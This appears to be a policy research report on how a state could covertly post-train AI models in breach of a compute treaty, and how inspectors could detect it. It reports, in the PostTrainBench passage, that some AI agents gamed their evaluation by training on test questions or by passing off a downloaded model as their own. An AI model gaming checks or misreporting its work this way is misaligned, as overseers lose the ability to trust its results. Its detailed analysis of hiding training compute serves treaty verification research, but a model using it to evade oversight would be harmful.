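| After RL that abandons the method B needs | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
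| After RL that strengthens that method | 90% | 20% | 55% | almost 100% |

In both cases, RL makes the model at least about three times as reliable. But the model that stopped using the rare method can no longer solve B, no matter how many attempts it gets, and the base model overtakes it by 1,000 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with RL to their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models solved more problems when both had one or a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when both had many. The base models could already produce the solutions that the RL models wrote. They concluded that the base model limits what RL can achieve, and that distillation can go further because it brings in new ways of reasoning from the teacher model.

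Later work is more mixed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title responds to Yue and colleagues, presents a method that chooses the order of the training problems. Cheng and colleagues saw the same reversal as Yue and colleagues on most mathematics tests, but not on a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, where RL raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. They also found that the model used fewer methods per question after RL (an average of 2.66, down from 3.24), but about 13% of its solutions used a method that had not appeared in any of the base model's 16 attempts.

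That doesn't prove that RL invented the methods, since a 17th attempt might have produced one. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that pass@k can rise even if RL only changes how often a model uses methods it already has. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, so its pass@1,000 is about 10%. If RL raises the success rate to 1%, pass@1,000 rises to almost 100%, even though the base model could already solve the problem.

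Shen and colleagues could look more closely by using chess, where they could calculate the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also reinforced wrong moves. As a result, RL raised pass@1 throughout, but pass@16 stayed almost flat for the larger models. Extra pretraining often improved pass@16 more than RL did.

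If RL mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, a state violating the treaty may need little compute, which would explain how ReasonMaxxer matched a much more expensive run for $25. But the state would need a stronger teacher model to get past the limits of its base model. If long RL runs can create new abilities, the state may gain more from a violation but would probably need more compute. The evidence suggests that RL mostly improves reliability on problems a model can already solve fairly often, and that larger changes are possible on problems it rarely solves.

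The distinction matters less in practice than it may seem. Where a program can check the answer, a state can run the permitted model 1,000 times and keep an attempt that works, without any RL. Long tasks are different, because small errors add up. In Microsoft AI's figures, the median software task took 249 turns. If a single mistake ruins the task, a model that gets each turn right 99% of the time finishes about 8% of such tasks, while one that gets each turn right 99.9% of the time finishes about 78%. Real models can recover from some mistakes, so the difference would be smaller, but a modest gain in reliability can still turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

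### What 1%, 10% and 100% would buy

The table below applies these curves to a state that has the same base model and methods as a leader but less RL compute. It is an illustration, not a forecast. The first row extends Ord's straight line for o3, at 15.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. The second assumes that each tenfold increase adds 6.5 index points, the gap between o1 and o3. The other rows use the S-curve with B = 1 and show how much of the leader's gain from RL the state would get.

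| Assumption | 1% of leader's RL compute | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score on Ord's line for o3 | 57% | 73% | 88% |
| Score on Anthropic's index | 136 | 142.5 | 149 |
| Share of gain, leader at 100 × C_mid | 51% | 92% | 100% |
| Share of gain, leader at 10 × C_mid | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| Share of gain, leader at C_mid | 2% | 18% | 100% |

Small violations look worthwhile, based on OpenAI's figures. A state that used 1% of the compute OpenAI used for o3's RL would get a model that scores 136 on the index, 9 points above GPT-4o and about level with GPT-4.5. With 10%, it would get the equivalent of o1.

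How much a cheat can gain with less compute than the leaders depends on where the leaders are on the S-curve for that task. On a skill they have almost perfected, such as school mathematics, they are far past the midpoint, and a cheat can get most of the gain with a tenth of their compute or less. On a skill that models are just beginning to learn, the leader may only have reached the midpoint, and a cheat with 1% of the compute would gain almost nothing. Cursor's long software tasks may have been closer to the second case, since the company found every increase in compute worthwhile.

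The leader's advantage on a new skill would shrink, however, if the threefold yearly saving also holds for RL, because C_mid would fall to a ninth of its original value in two years. A state with 10% of the leader's original compute would then get 95% of the leader's original gain, up from 18%, even on a skill where the leader had only reached the midpoint. A state with 1% of that compute would get 17%, up from 2%.

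## How much compute a secret programme would need in total

These comparisons count only the run that produces the finished model. Before that run, a developer tests methods on smaller models, generates training data and abandons attempts that go wrong. A secret programme would also have to hide the chips used for this work, or find a way to do without it.

### Experiments before the final run

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, but MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Most of their models are public, so Denain and Wu could estimate how much of that money went on final runs. They converted Epoch AI's estimate of each model's training FLOP to dollars using a chip's speed, an assumed utilisation and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They matched each year of spending to the models that came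 out one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's research some months before release. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

| Company | Research compute spending in a year | Share spent on final runs | All research compute as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

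These estimates are very uncertain, especially for MiniMax. About 40% of its training total comes from one video model, and Denain and Wu could only place that model's cost between $5 million and $51 million.

The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments lose more chip time than final runs to failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so their share of FLOP would probably be smaller. Spending is still the more useful measure for a state trying to hide its hardware, because idle chips are as hard to conceal as busy ones.

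A follower may get by with fewer experiments. Besides copying a leader's outputs, it can learn from publications and rumours, and Denain and Wu note that just knowing something can be done narrows the search. Some followers have to run fewer experiments because they have less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. But the share Z.ai spends on experiments is close to OpenAI's, so being a follower does not automatically remove the need for them.

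A multiple of 4 to 10 is probably somewhat high for a state that cheats. The companies' budgets also cover pretraining research, which the state can skip, and work on several products at once. The state might not need to hide all of its experiments either. MIRI's draft treaty leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted, so the state could test methods openly on small models, unless the treaty also restricted research.

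### Why reinforcement learning leaves chips idle

The number of chips also depends on utilisation. The 40% assumed so far suits pretraining, where a chip processes long passages of text at once. In RL, the model must first write its rollouts one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the A100, an older Nvidia chip. The chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second but read only 2 trillion bytes, so it must do 156 operations for each byte it reads to stay fully occupied. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 billion bytes, and generating one token takes 140 billion operations. That is one operation per byte, which uses 0.6% of the chip's arithmetic speed.

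Developers get round this by generating many rollouts at once, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. With 64 rollouts, the chip performs 64 operations per byte and can reach at most 41% of its full speed. Running many at once is harder when rollouts are long, because fewer fit in a chip's memory.

Rollouts also finish at different times, and in the simplest form of RL every chip waits for the slowest rollout before the weights change. In *RollPacker*'s (2025) tasks, three quarters of the rollouts were about 1,100 tokens or shorter, but the longest ran to 16,000. Chip activity peaked near 80% at the start of the rollout stage and dropped to zero on each chip once its short rollouts were done. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout stage. *JigsawRL* (2026) notes that chips also wait when a model calls an outside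 tool.

These activity figures can't be used directly in the formula that converts FLOP to days, because a chip at 80% activity may be using a far smaller share of its arithmetic speed. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) warns that a chip can look busy for reasons that have little to do with useful work.

The way an RL run divides its time gives a better estimate. By the rule of thumb in the first section, training accounts for 6 of every 8 FLOP and generation for the other 2. If the chips reach 40% utilisation while training, then over the whole run

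utilisation = (1 − rollouts' share of the time) × 40% × 8/6

Rollouts took about 70% of the time in *RollPacker* and nearly 70% in *EfficientRollout* (2026), which gives 16%. In *History Rhymes* they took 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model, which gives 8.5% and 4.8%. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% in their main text, in line with these results, but 1% to 10% in their appendix. Neither range comes from measurements, and 10% is a reasonable middle value.

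Good engineering recovers some of the loss. SemiAnalysis describes swapping in new weights while slow rollouts are still running, which can double the number of training steps in a given time. In one set-up on H200s, *TIDE* (2026) attributes only 8.4% of a run's chip-hours to uneven rollouts. But *TIDE* compares that run with the fastest generation the memory allows, so much of the chips' arithmetic capacity could still have been idle.

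### From a training run to a number of chips

Suppose a state allows 100 days for the final run and uses H100s in 16-bit arithmetic at 10% utilisation. Each chip then contributes about 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP. The last two columns add experiments, assuming the state does them in the same 100 days and all its research takes 4 times the chip time of the final run, as at MiniMax, or 10 times, as at OpenAI.

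| Final run | H100s for the final run | With experiments (4 times) | With experiments (10 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 120 | 470 | 1,200 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,200 | 4,700 | 11,700 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 11,700 | 47,000 | 117,000 |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 35,000 | 140,000 | 350,000 |

The lower utilisation makes MIRI's 16-chip rule look stronger than it did in the first section. At 40% utilisation, a state with 16 undeclared chips could reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in half a year. At 10%, it would need two years, or eight to twenty if it also ran experiments on those chips. A state that wants to run RL up to the limit within a few months has to hide hundreds of chips. But utilisation can stay closer to that of pretraining when a model is fine-tuned on another model's answers, because the student model doesn't have to generate rollouts.

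The next table shows how sensitive these estimates are to their assumptions. It starts from the 10^24 FLOP run without experiments, which needs 1,200 chips, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the final run | 10^23 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 120 to 35,000 |
| Utilisation | 20% to 1% | 600 to 11,700 |
| All research as a multiple of the final run | 1 to 10 | 1,200 to 11,700 |
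| Length of the final run | one year to 100 days | 320 to 1,200 |
| Arithmetic | 8-bit to 16-bit | 600 to 1,200 |

The size of the run has by far the largest effect on the total, with a 300-fold range, and there is also the least evidence for it. Utilisation has the second-largest effect only if 1% is realistic. If it stays between 5% and 20%, it changes the total fourfold, which is less than the effect of experiments. Using a second model to grade the rollouts adds only about a quarter to the FLOP.

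Published chip-hours give a chip count without a guess about utilisation. The 147,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek spent on R1 equal 61 chips running for 100 days, or about 250 to 610 chips if experiments are included. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes a more recent run on harder tasks. The company trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with RL for 18 days on 144 H200s, using only 1,200 tasks but sessions of up to a million tokens. That is about 62,000 GPU-hours, or 26 chips for 100 days. At 10% utilisation, the run would have used around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of MIRI's limit.

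The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a very difficult test of long command-line tasks, rose from 5.6% to 12.0%. On six other tests it gained only 0.4 to 4 points. So a run that 16 such chips could complete in about five months roughly doubled the success rate on one kind of long task, though the model still failed 88% of the time. The 18 days presumably exclude RadixArk's trial runs and the time spent building the tasks.

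### Tasks and graders

RadixArk attributes much of its result to carefully designed tasks, which a developer cannot get just by adding chips. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but developers have to build most RL tasks themselves. Each task needs an environment (software in which the model can act) and a way to score what the model does.

In January 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that more than 35 companies were selling reinforcement learning environments, most of them start-ups with fewer than 20 employees. Some copy well-known websites so that a model can practise ordering a meal or booking a trip. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. Other firms recruit doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to design tasks, write reference solutions and set grading criteria. Surge, one of the largest, had yearly revenue close to $1 billion.

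A state could afford both the training environments and the compute, since 300 copied websites would cost $6 million and renting 4,700 H100s for 100 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $23 million. Keeping the programme secret is harder, because every supplier and contractor learns something about what the buyer wants to train, and contracts with experts typically last at least three months. If a treaty banned most post-training, lawful customers would also stop buying, and a state that continued would stand out.

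For software tasks, the state may not need suppliers. SWE-rebench, a project described by SemiAnalysis, makes tasks from public code with almost no human labour. It starts from 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to open-source projects and keeps those that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model writes instructions for installing each project. The pipeline then checks that at least one test fails before the fix and that all the relevant tests pass after it. About one change in twenty survives, which leaves 21,336 tasks. This free pipeline therefore supplies almost as many tasks as the 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub that DeepSeek used to train V3.2. A related project, SWE-smith, makes tasks by having a language model introduce bugs into working programs. Prime Intellect also runs a public hub where anyone can share environments.

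A state can also benefit from reinforcement learning environments that other developers bought. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that such environments did much to improve Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Both models have open weights, so anyone can start from them and get that improvement without paying for the environments.

Work in the physical world is the main exception. A model can attempt a coding problem 64 times for very little money, but SemiAnalysis estimates that a single biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars and takes several hours or more. Eight attempts at one task could cost several thousand dollars before any training. A state could train on published results instead, but they often contradict each other even on basic questions. Grading is also harder where no program can check the answer. People still write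 most grading criteria, although some companies are trying to have models write them.

### Staff and automated post-training

A secret programme would also need the skills to get its RL system working. SemiAnalysis divides an open-source RL system into a generator that writes rollouts, an environment and a trainer that adjusts the weights, and a fault in any of them can spoil a run. The software is public, and small companies now use it to train custom models for businesses, usually starting from Alibaba's Qwen. So people outside the leading developers have the necessary skills, at least for small models. But each person the programme recruits might reveal it, so it would gain a lot from handing the work to AI agents.

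*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can post-train a model. Each agent got a small base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one test to improve it on, an internet connection and ten hours on one H100. The agent had to find data, write the training code and submit a finished model. The study used four base models and seven tests, which covered mathematics, science, programming, software tool use, medical advice and creative writing.

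In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to program. It started with 203,178 examples, lost almost six hours when the job timed out, then tried again with 20,000. Gemma went from solving none of the problems to solving 37%, and running Claude cost $4.62.

The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' developers. Without post-training, the models scored 7.5%, but they reached 18.1% when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt, so the agent's training achieved less than the rise from 7.5% to 23.2% suggests. Agents did better on narrow targets. One raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software tools correctly, compared with 67% for Google's version, though Google had trained its version for general use and the agent only had to pass one test.

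Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. A secret programme that relied on such agents could end up with a model that looks better than it is, and would have few outsiders to check the results.

In the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark predicted that within two years a model would be able to pick an open-weight model and improve it for a given purpose on its own. Progress since the original test has been fast. By November 2026 the best result on the same seven tests had reached 39.0%, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026). Agents had closed 72% of the gap between the scores of the untrained models and the developers' versions, up from 36% in the original test.

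*TrainExplorer* splits the work between several agents. One draws up possible strategies from a library of more than 300 papers, and the others propose, carry out and analyse experiments that change one component at a time to identify what caused an improvement. The system runs on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol working alone (36.2%). GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% with an ordinary agent program. *TrainExplorer* is still weak on broad or difficult skills. It reached 11% on competition mathematics, against 29% for the developers' versions, and 35% on creative writing, against 70%.

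Models can also learn to do post-training. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, automatically built 281 practice environments from research papers and an existing evaluation platform. They recorded stronger models working in these environments and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion weights on 324 good sessions. Its score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, level with GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. A state could run such an agent on its own hardware, where no outside company could notice the agent's work.

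However, all these tests are far smaller than a treaty violation would be. Ten hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, 7,000 times less than MIRI's limit, and none of the tests requires an agent to keep hundreds of chips working together for months. Agents also seem unable, so far, to take over AI research as a whole. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that they can't, based on early evidence from an evaluation called InnovationEval.

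That matters less to a state that repeats a published recipe than to a leading developer. Agents may not reduce the number of chips the state needs, though, because they replace skilled judgement partly with trial and error and need hardware of their own to run on. In Rank and colleagues' test, the fees for the best agent were $600 to $750 for the whole set of tasks, while renting the chips for the training cost at most $840.

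On balance, tasks and staff are a weaker obstacle than chips, at least in software and mathematics, where the tasks, the training code and increasingly the labour are available to anyone. In those fields, a state following a published recipe might manage with less than MiniMax's multiple of 4. If all its research took only twice the chip time of the final run, 10^24 FLOP of RL would require about 2,300 H100s for 100 days. In biology, or on long tasks for which nobody has published a working recipe, the state would need to do far more of its own research, and 4,700 to 11,700 H100s is the safer estimate.

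## What size of facility inspectors would notice, and whether the work must sit in one place

An H100 draws about one kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, so a cluster of 4,700 to 11,700 needs roughly 5 to 12 megawatts (MW). Outsiders using published methods begin to have trouble finding data centres that are about this small.

### Buildings and power use

Most of the evidence comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who examine how the signs of a data centre become harder to detect as it gets smaller. They measure facilities in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed. They find that cooling equipment best distinguishes a data centre from other buildings.

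A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but has to get rid of 10 MW of heat, which requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd in a satellite image. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses a type of air-conditioning unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

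The 10 MW boundary comes largely from a test of satellite images. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that judges whether an image shows a data centre. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four misses are weak evidence that small sites can't be detected, because a classifier that could find 30% of them would still miss four in a row about a quarter of the time (0.7^4 = 0.24). The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit may be well below 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten write that one open study can show that detection is possible at 10 MW but can't establish the smallest facility anyone could detect, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

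Electricity use also becomes less informative as facilities get smaller. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW, the power that 100 H100s need, and millions of ordinary American businesses use about as much. Even a steady 10 MW load does not prove that a site is training AI, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. Power records are most useful alongside satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary may use far more electricity than an ordinary building would. But inspectors need the local utility to cooperate, and a cheating state could prevent that.

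All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten draw different conclusions when a state is:

| H100-equivalents | Power | If nobody hides the facility | If a state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but inspectors cannot rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | Inspectors cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from ordinary businesses | Harder still |
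| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinguishing sign from outside | No distinguishing sign from outside |

The low-compute recipes need facilities far too small for these methods to detect. By the previous section's estimates, a final run at MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP needs about 120 H100s for 100 days, and one of 10^24 FLOP needs about 1,200. A run on the scale of Cursor's Composer 2.5 needs about 35,000 for the same period. Inspectors would probably notice a facility of that size if it stood in the open, but they might miss it if the state hid it. Heavier RL therefore gives inspectors a real chance of finding the building.

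### Counting chips

Inspectors could also start from the total number of chips in the world and try to locate them all. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are in the count for China and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of this remainder too. That would leave about a million chips, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

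Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities and a full search would find more. A treaty would also require governments to declare what they have. Still, 15% is far below the 98.5% of chips that Plan A would require to be in audited sites.

A million chips is also a very loose bound. If they were as fast as H100s, they would be enough for 28 simultaneous runs on the scale of Composer 2.5. To rule out one such run by counting chips alone, inspectors would have to account for 99.8% of the world's chips. For a run of 10^23 FLOP, they would have to account for 99.9994%, and no inventory is likely to be that complete.

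The gap could grow as the world makes more chips. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the median estimate for a secret project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for detection. This estimate is for a future scenario with many more chips than exist today.

### People and purchases

A programme that looks ordinary from above may still be discovered through its suppliers and staff. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' records can reveal an undeclared site. News reports and social media posts about a construction project can also reveal one.

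The cost of the chips would help investigators. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 35,000 H100s cost about $1.1 billion, not counting the building, the network or the power supply. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that purchases of this size are easy to detect when private companies in market economies make them. A government is harder to audit, and it may have bought the chips years before the treaty.

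Scher and Thiergart rate human sources (spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors) as highly feasible and think inspectors could start using them within a year. MIRI calls whistleblower protection an easy first step that requires no technical research. Investigators could also watch for AI specialists who leave their public jobs at about the same time. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues and the earlier catalogue by Scher and Thiergart include monitoring researchers' employment.

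How much human sources help depends heavily on the number of people who know. If each of n people has an independent probability p of exposing the programme, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, a team of 20 has an 18% chance of exposure and a team of 300 has a 95% chance. But if p is 0.1%, which may be more realistic where whistleblowers face prison, the larger team's chance falls to 26%. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other private groups but gives them a low rating against states, because a programme run by one government can't easily reach insiders who work for another. Human sources are therefore of quite uncertain value against states, the kind of cheat this debate is about, though their value rises with the size of the secret programme.

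A tip from a human source also makes inspections practical. Rahman cites the United States and Russia, which inspected each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. At that rate, inspectors choosing at random among the world's 10,000 or more data centres above 0.1 MW would visit fewer than one in 500 each year.

### Rollouts in one place, weight updates in another

So far this section has treated a secret programme as a single facility. Pretraining usually needs one, because its chips must constantly exchange gradients, the proposed changes to every weight. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts this traffic at about 1.3 terabytes per training step for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. Only the fast links inside a data centre can handle that comfortably.

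RL divides into two jobs. One group of chips, the trainer, adjusts the weights and exchanges gradients as in pretraining. The rest generate rollouts, for which they need only the current weights and a set of tasks. Machines working on different rollouts don't need to communicate with each other, and they send text back to the trainer. At two bytes per token, a rollout of a million tokens takes only 2 megabytes.

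The trainer has to send new weights to the rollout machines after each step, and for a large model this can take longer than generating the rollouts. Developers avoid waiting by letting the rollout machines continue with weights a step or more out of date while the new ones arrive. The trainer can still learn from these rollouts, because rollouts from a slightly older model also show which approaches succeed.

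*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated that reinforcement learning can be spread across machines connected over the open internet. Prime Intellect trained QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on one cluster while volunteers around the world generated rollouts. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) counts more than 800 machines in the network. Sending out the 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average. In the run with shorter answers, a full batch of checked rollouts was ready about 22 minutes after that. A training step also took about 22 minutes, so the trainer's chips rarely had to wait.

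In INTELLECT-2, the rollout machines used about 4.5 times as much compute as the trainer. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes only a third as much arithmetic as training on it, but the run discarded every group of rollouts that provided no training signal. Harder tasks should shift the balance further towards rollouts, because more attempts fail.

The model improved only slightly, gaining 2.2 points on the mathematics test AIME 2024 and 1.7 on a set of programming problems, but losing 1.9 on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues think this is mainly because QwQ-32B had already been through extensive RL. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that spread-out RL can keep its chips busy, but weak evidence that it can produce a much better model.

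In later systems, the trainer has to send far less data because it can send only the weights whose stored values have changed. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *AuroraRL* that only about 1% to 3% of a model's stored weights change in one RL step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes this to small steps combined with rounding. Rollout machines usually hold each weight in a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, while an RL step moves a weight by something like 0.000001. At that rate, only about one weight in 60 reaches a new stored value at each step.

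For a model with 8 billion weights, this made each transfer 79 times smaller. Ruan and colleagues trained models with 4 to 14 billion weights in up to four regions across North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific, and came within 9% of the speed of an ideal single data centre. The method itself did not reduce the models' quality, because the rollout machines received exactly the same weights as they would have in one building. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a smaller test, with the trainer for a 9-billion-weight model in one data centre and the rollout machines in another. Better handling of the weight transfers cut a training step from 68 seconds to 60.

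These are small models, but Cursor has used the same approach on one of the largest open models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that its RL run used AI chips in three regions and generated rollouts in the United States and Europe. A full 16-bit copy of this trillion-weight model would take about 2,000 gigabytes. Cursor sent only the changes, which came to a few gigabytes per step, and training never had to wait for them. The run also continued through several outages at the sites that generated rollouts.

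In the studies of RL efficiency in the previous section, rollouts took between 70% and 91% of the chips' time. If a state generated all of them elsewhere, a run that needed 35,000 H100s in total would need only about 3,000 to 10,500 at the trainer's site. Satellite detection is unreliable for facilities of that size, even if the state doesn't try to hide them. Most of the experiments that precede the final run are smaller and separate, so they add more to the total number of chips than to the size of the largest building. A programme's most conspicuous site could therefore be several times smaller than the chip totals estimated in the previous section suggest.

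Companies still prefer to run the work in one place when they can. Prime Intellect did so with the larger INTELLECT-3, according to Epoch AI. Ordinary developers have little reason to accept the extra engineering and slower links that come with splitting the work across sites, but a state facing inspections might. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips they already monitor are doing, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to tell RL rollouts from ordinary use of a model.

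### Spreading the weight updates as well

The trainer may not need a single site either. In DiLoCo, the standard method for distributing training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then average their changes and start again from the result. They communicate far less often this way, but the copies drift apart between averaging rounds, so the resulting model is somewhat worse than one trained on a single large cluster. Epoch AI notes that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and that, by a simple extrapolation, training the same model across 10,000 sites would require six times as much compute.

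Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to test how far distributed training could go if every site stayed below the 16-H100 limit in MIRI's draft treaty and had only a household-grade internet connection. The simulations allow runs of up to two years and cover pretraining, because it needs the most communication. Rahman expects RL and fine-tuning to be easier to distribute.

| Compute, after losses from spreading | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute one cluster would need for an equally good model |
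|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The configuration in the first row slightly overshoots its target. The last column is lower for large runs mainly because each site has too little memory for a model of the ideal size, so the programme has to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. At 10^26 FLOP this wastes nearly four fifths of the compute. Rahman estimates that at 10^25 FLOP a spread-out run costs about three times as much as a centralised one, which would deter most companies but perhaps not a government.

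The simulator extrapolates far beyond what developers have done. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the formulas for lost efficiency come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman applies them to up to 250 times as many. The result for 10^26 FLOP is little more than an educated guess, though the one for 10^24 is fairly close to existing practice.

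Epoch AI is more doubtful that anyone will reach the frontier this way. At the end of 2025, the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralised ones. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI does not expect it to catch up this decade. Its main reason is that volunteers and small companies will struggle to gather enough chips. But a state that already owns the chips doesn't have that problem, and Epoch AI considers the technical side feasible.

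*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates these internet projects from companies linking several of their own large data centres. Linking large sites does little to hide a programme. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread across a dozen sites, each of which would need more than 80 times the power of the smallest facility that satellites reliably find. Training spread across many small sites would be harder to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if such training keeps scaling up, large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

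### MIRI's limit on memory

MIRI has changed its draft treaty in response. The original rule already forbade an undeclared network of small sites, but an inspector who found one site would see a cluster below the limit and might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

The original rule also counted only a cluster's speed, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A cluster of these chips could stay under the limit and still hold a much larger model than 16 H100s can, which reduces the losses from spreading the work across sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds the limit on memory, set at 1,280 gigabytes, the total memory of 16 H100s.

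In Rahman's simulations, this memory limit cuts the largest model that one unregistered site can train from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. To match the quality of the larger model, a violator would need about five times as many sites, and a 10^25 FLOP model would cost about 50% more. (MIRI said a month before Rahman's paper that the cost would nearly double.) The extra sites matter more than the money because each one needs equipment, maintenance and people. Baker and colleagues expect that a very scattered network would require many accomplices. The burden on everyone else is small, since a standard eight-chip server has only half as much memory as the limit allows.

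But these estimates are for pretraining, and the rule may do less against covert post-training. A site that only generates rollouts has to store the model's weights but not the extra data that training needs, and even DeepSeek-V3's weights fit within the limit. Updating all the weights takes far more memory, so the trainer would normally have to be in a reportable cluster or split across several sites. Training only a low-rank adapter takes less memory, which would weaken this constraint.

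### Tracking chips one by one

If the work can be spread out, a large total exposes a state only when inspectors keep track of individual chips. Spreading then becomes a disadvantage for the violator, because it wastes compute and so requires more chips. Rahman rates a chip register as highly effective against private groups, and no measure gets a higher rating than it does against states:

| Measure | Effect against private groups | Effect against states |
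|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Limit on memory | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Rahman recommends only the first four measures. Capping bandwidth would mean restricting ordinary households' internet connections.

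A register would record each chip from manufacture to disposal. This is realistic for new chips because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

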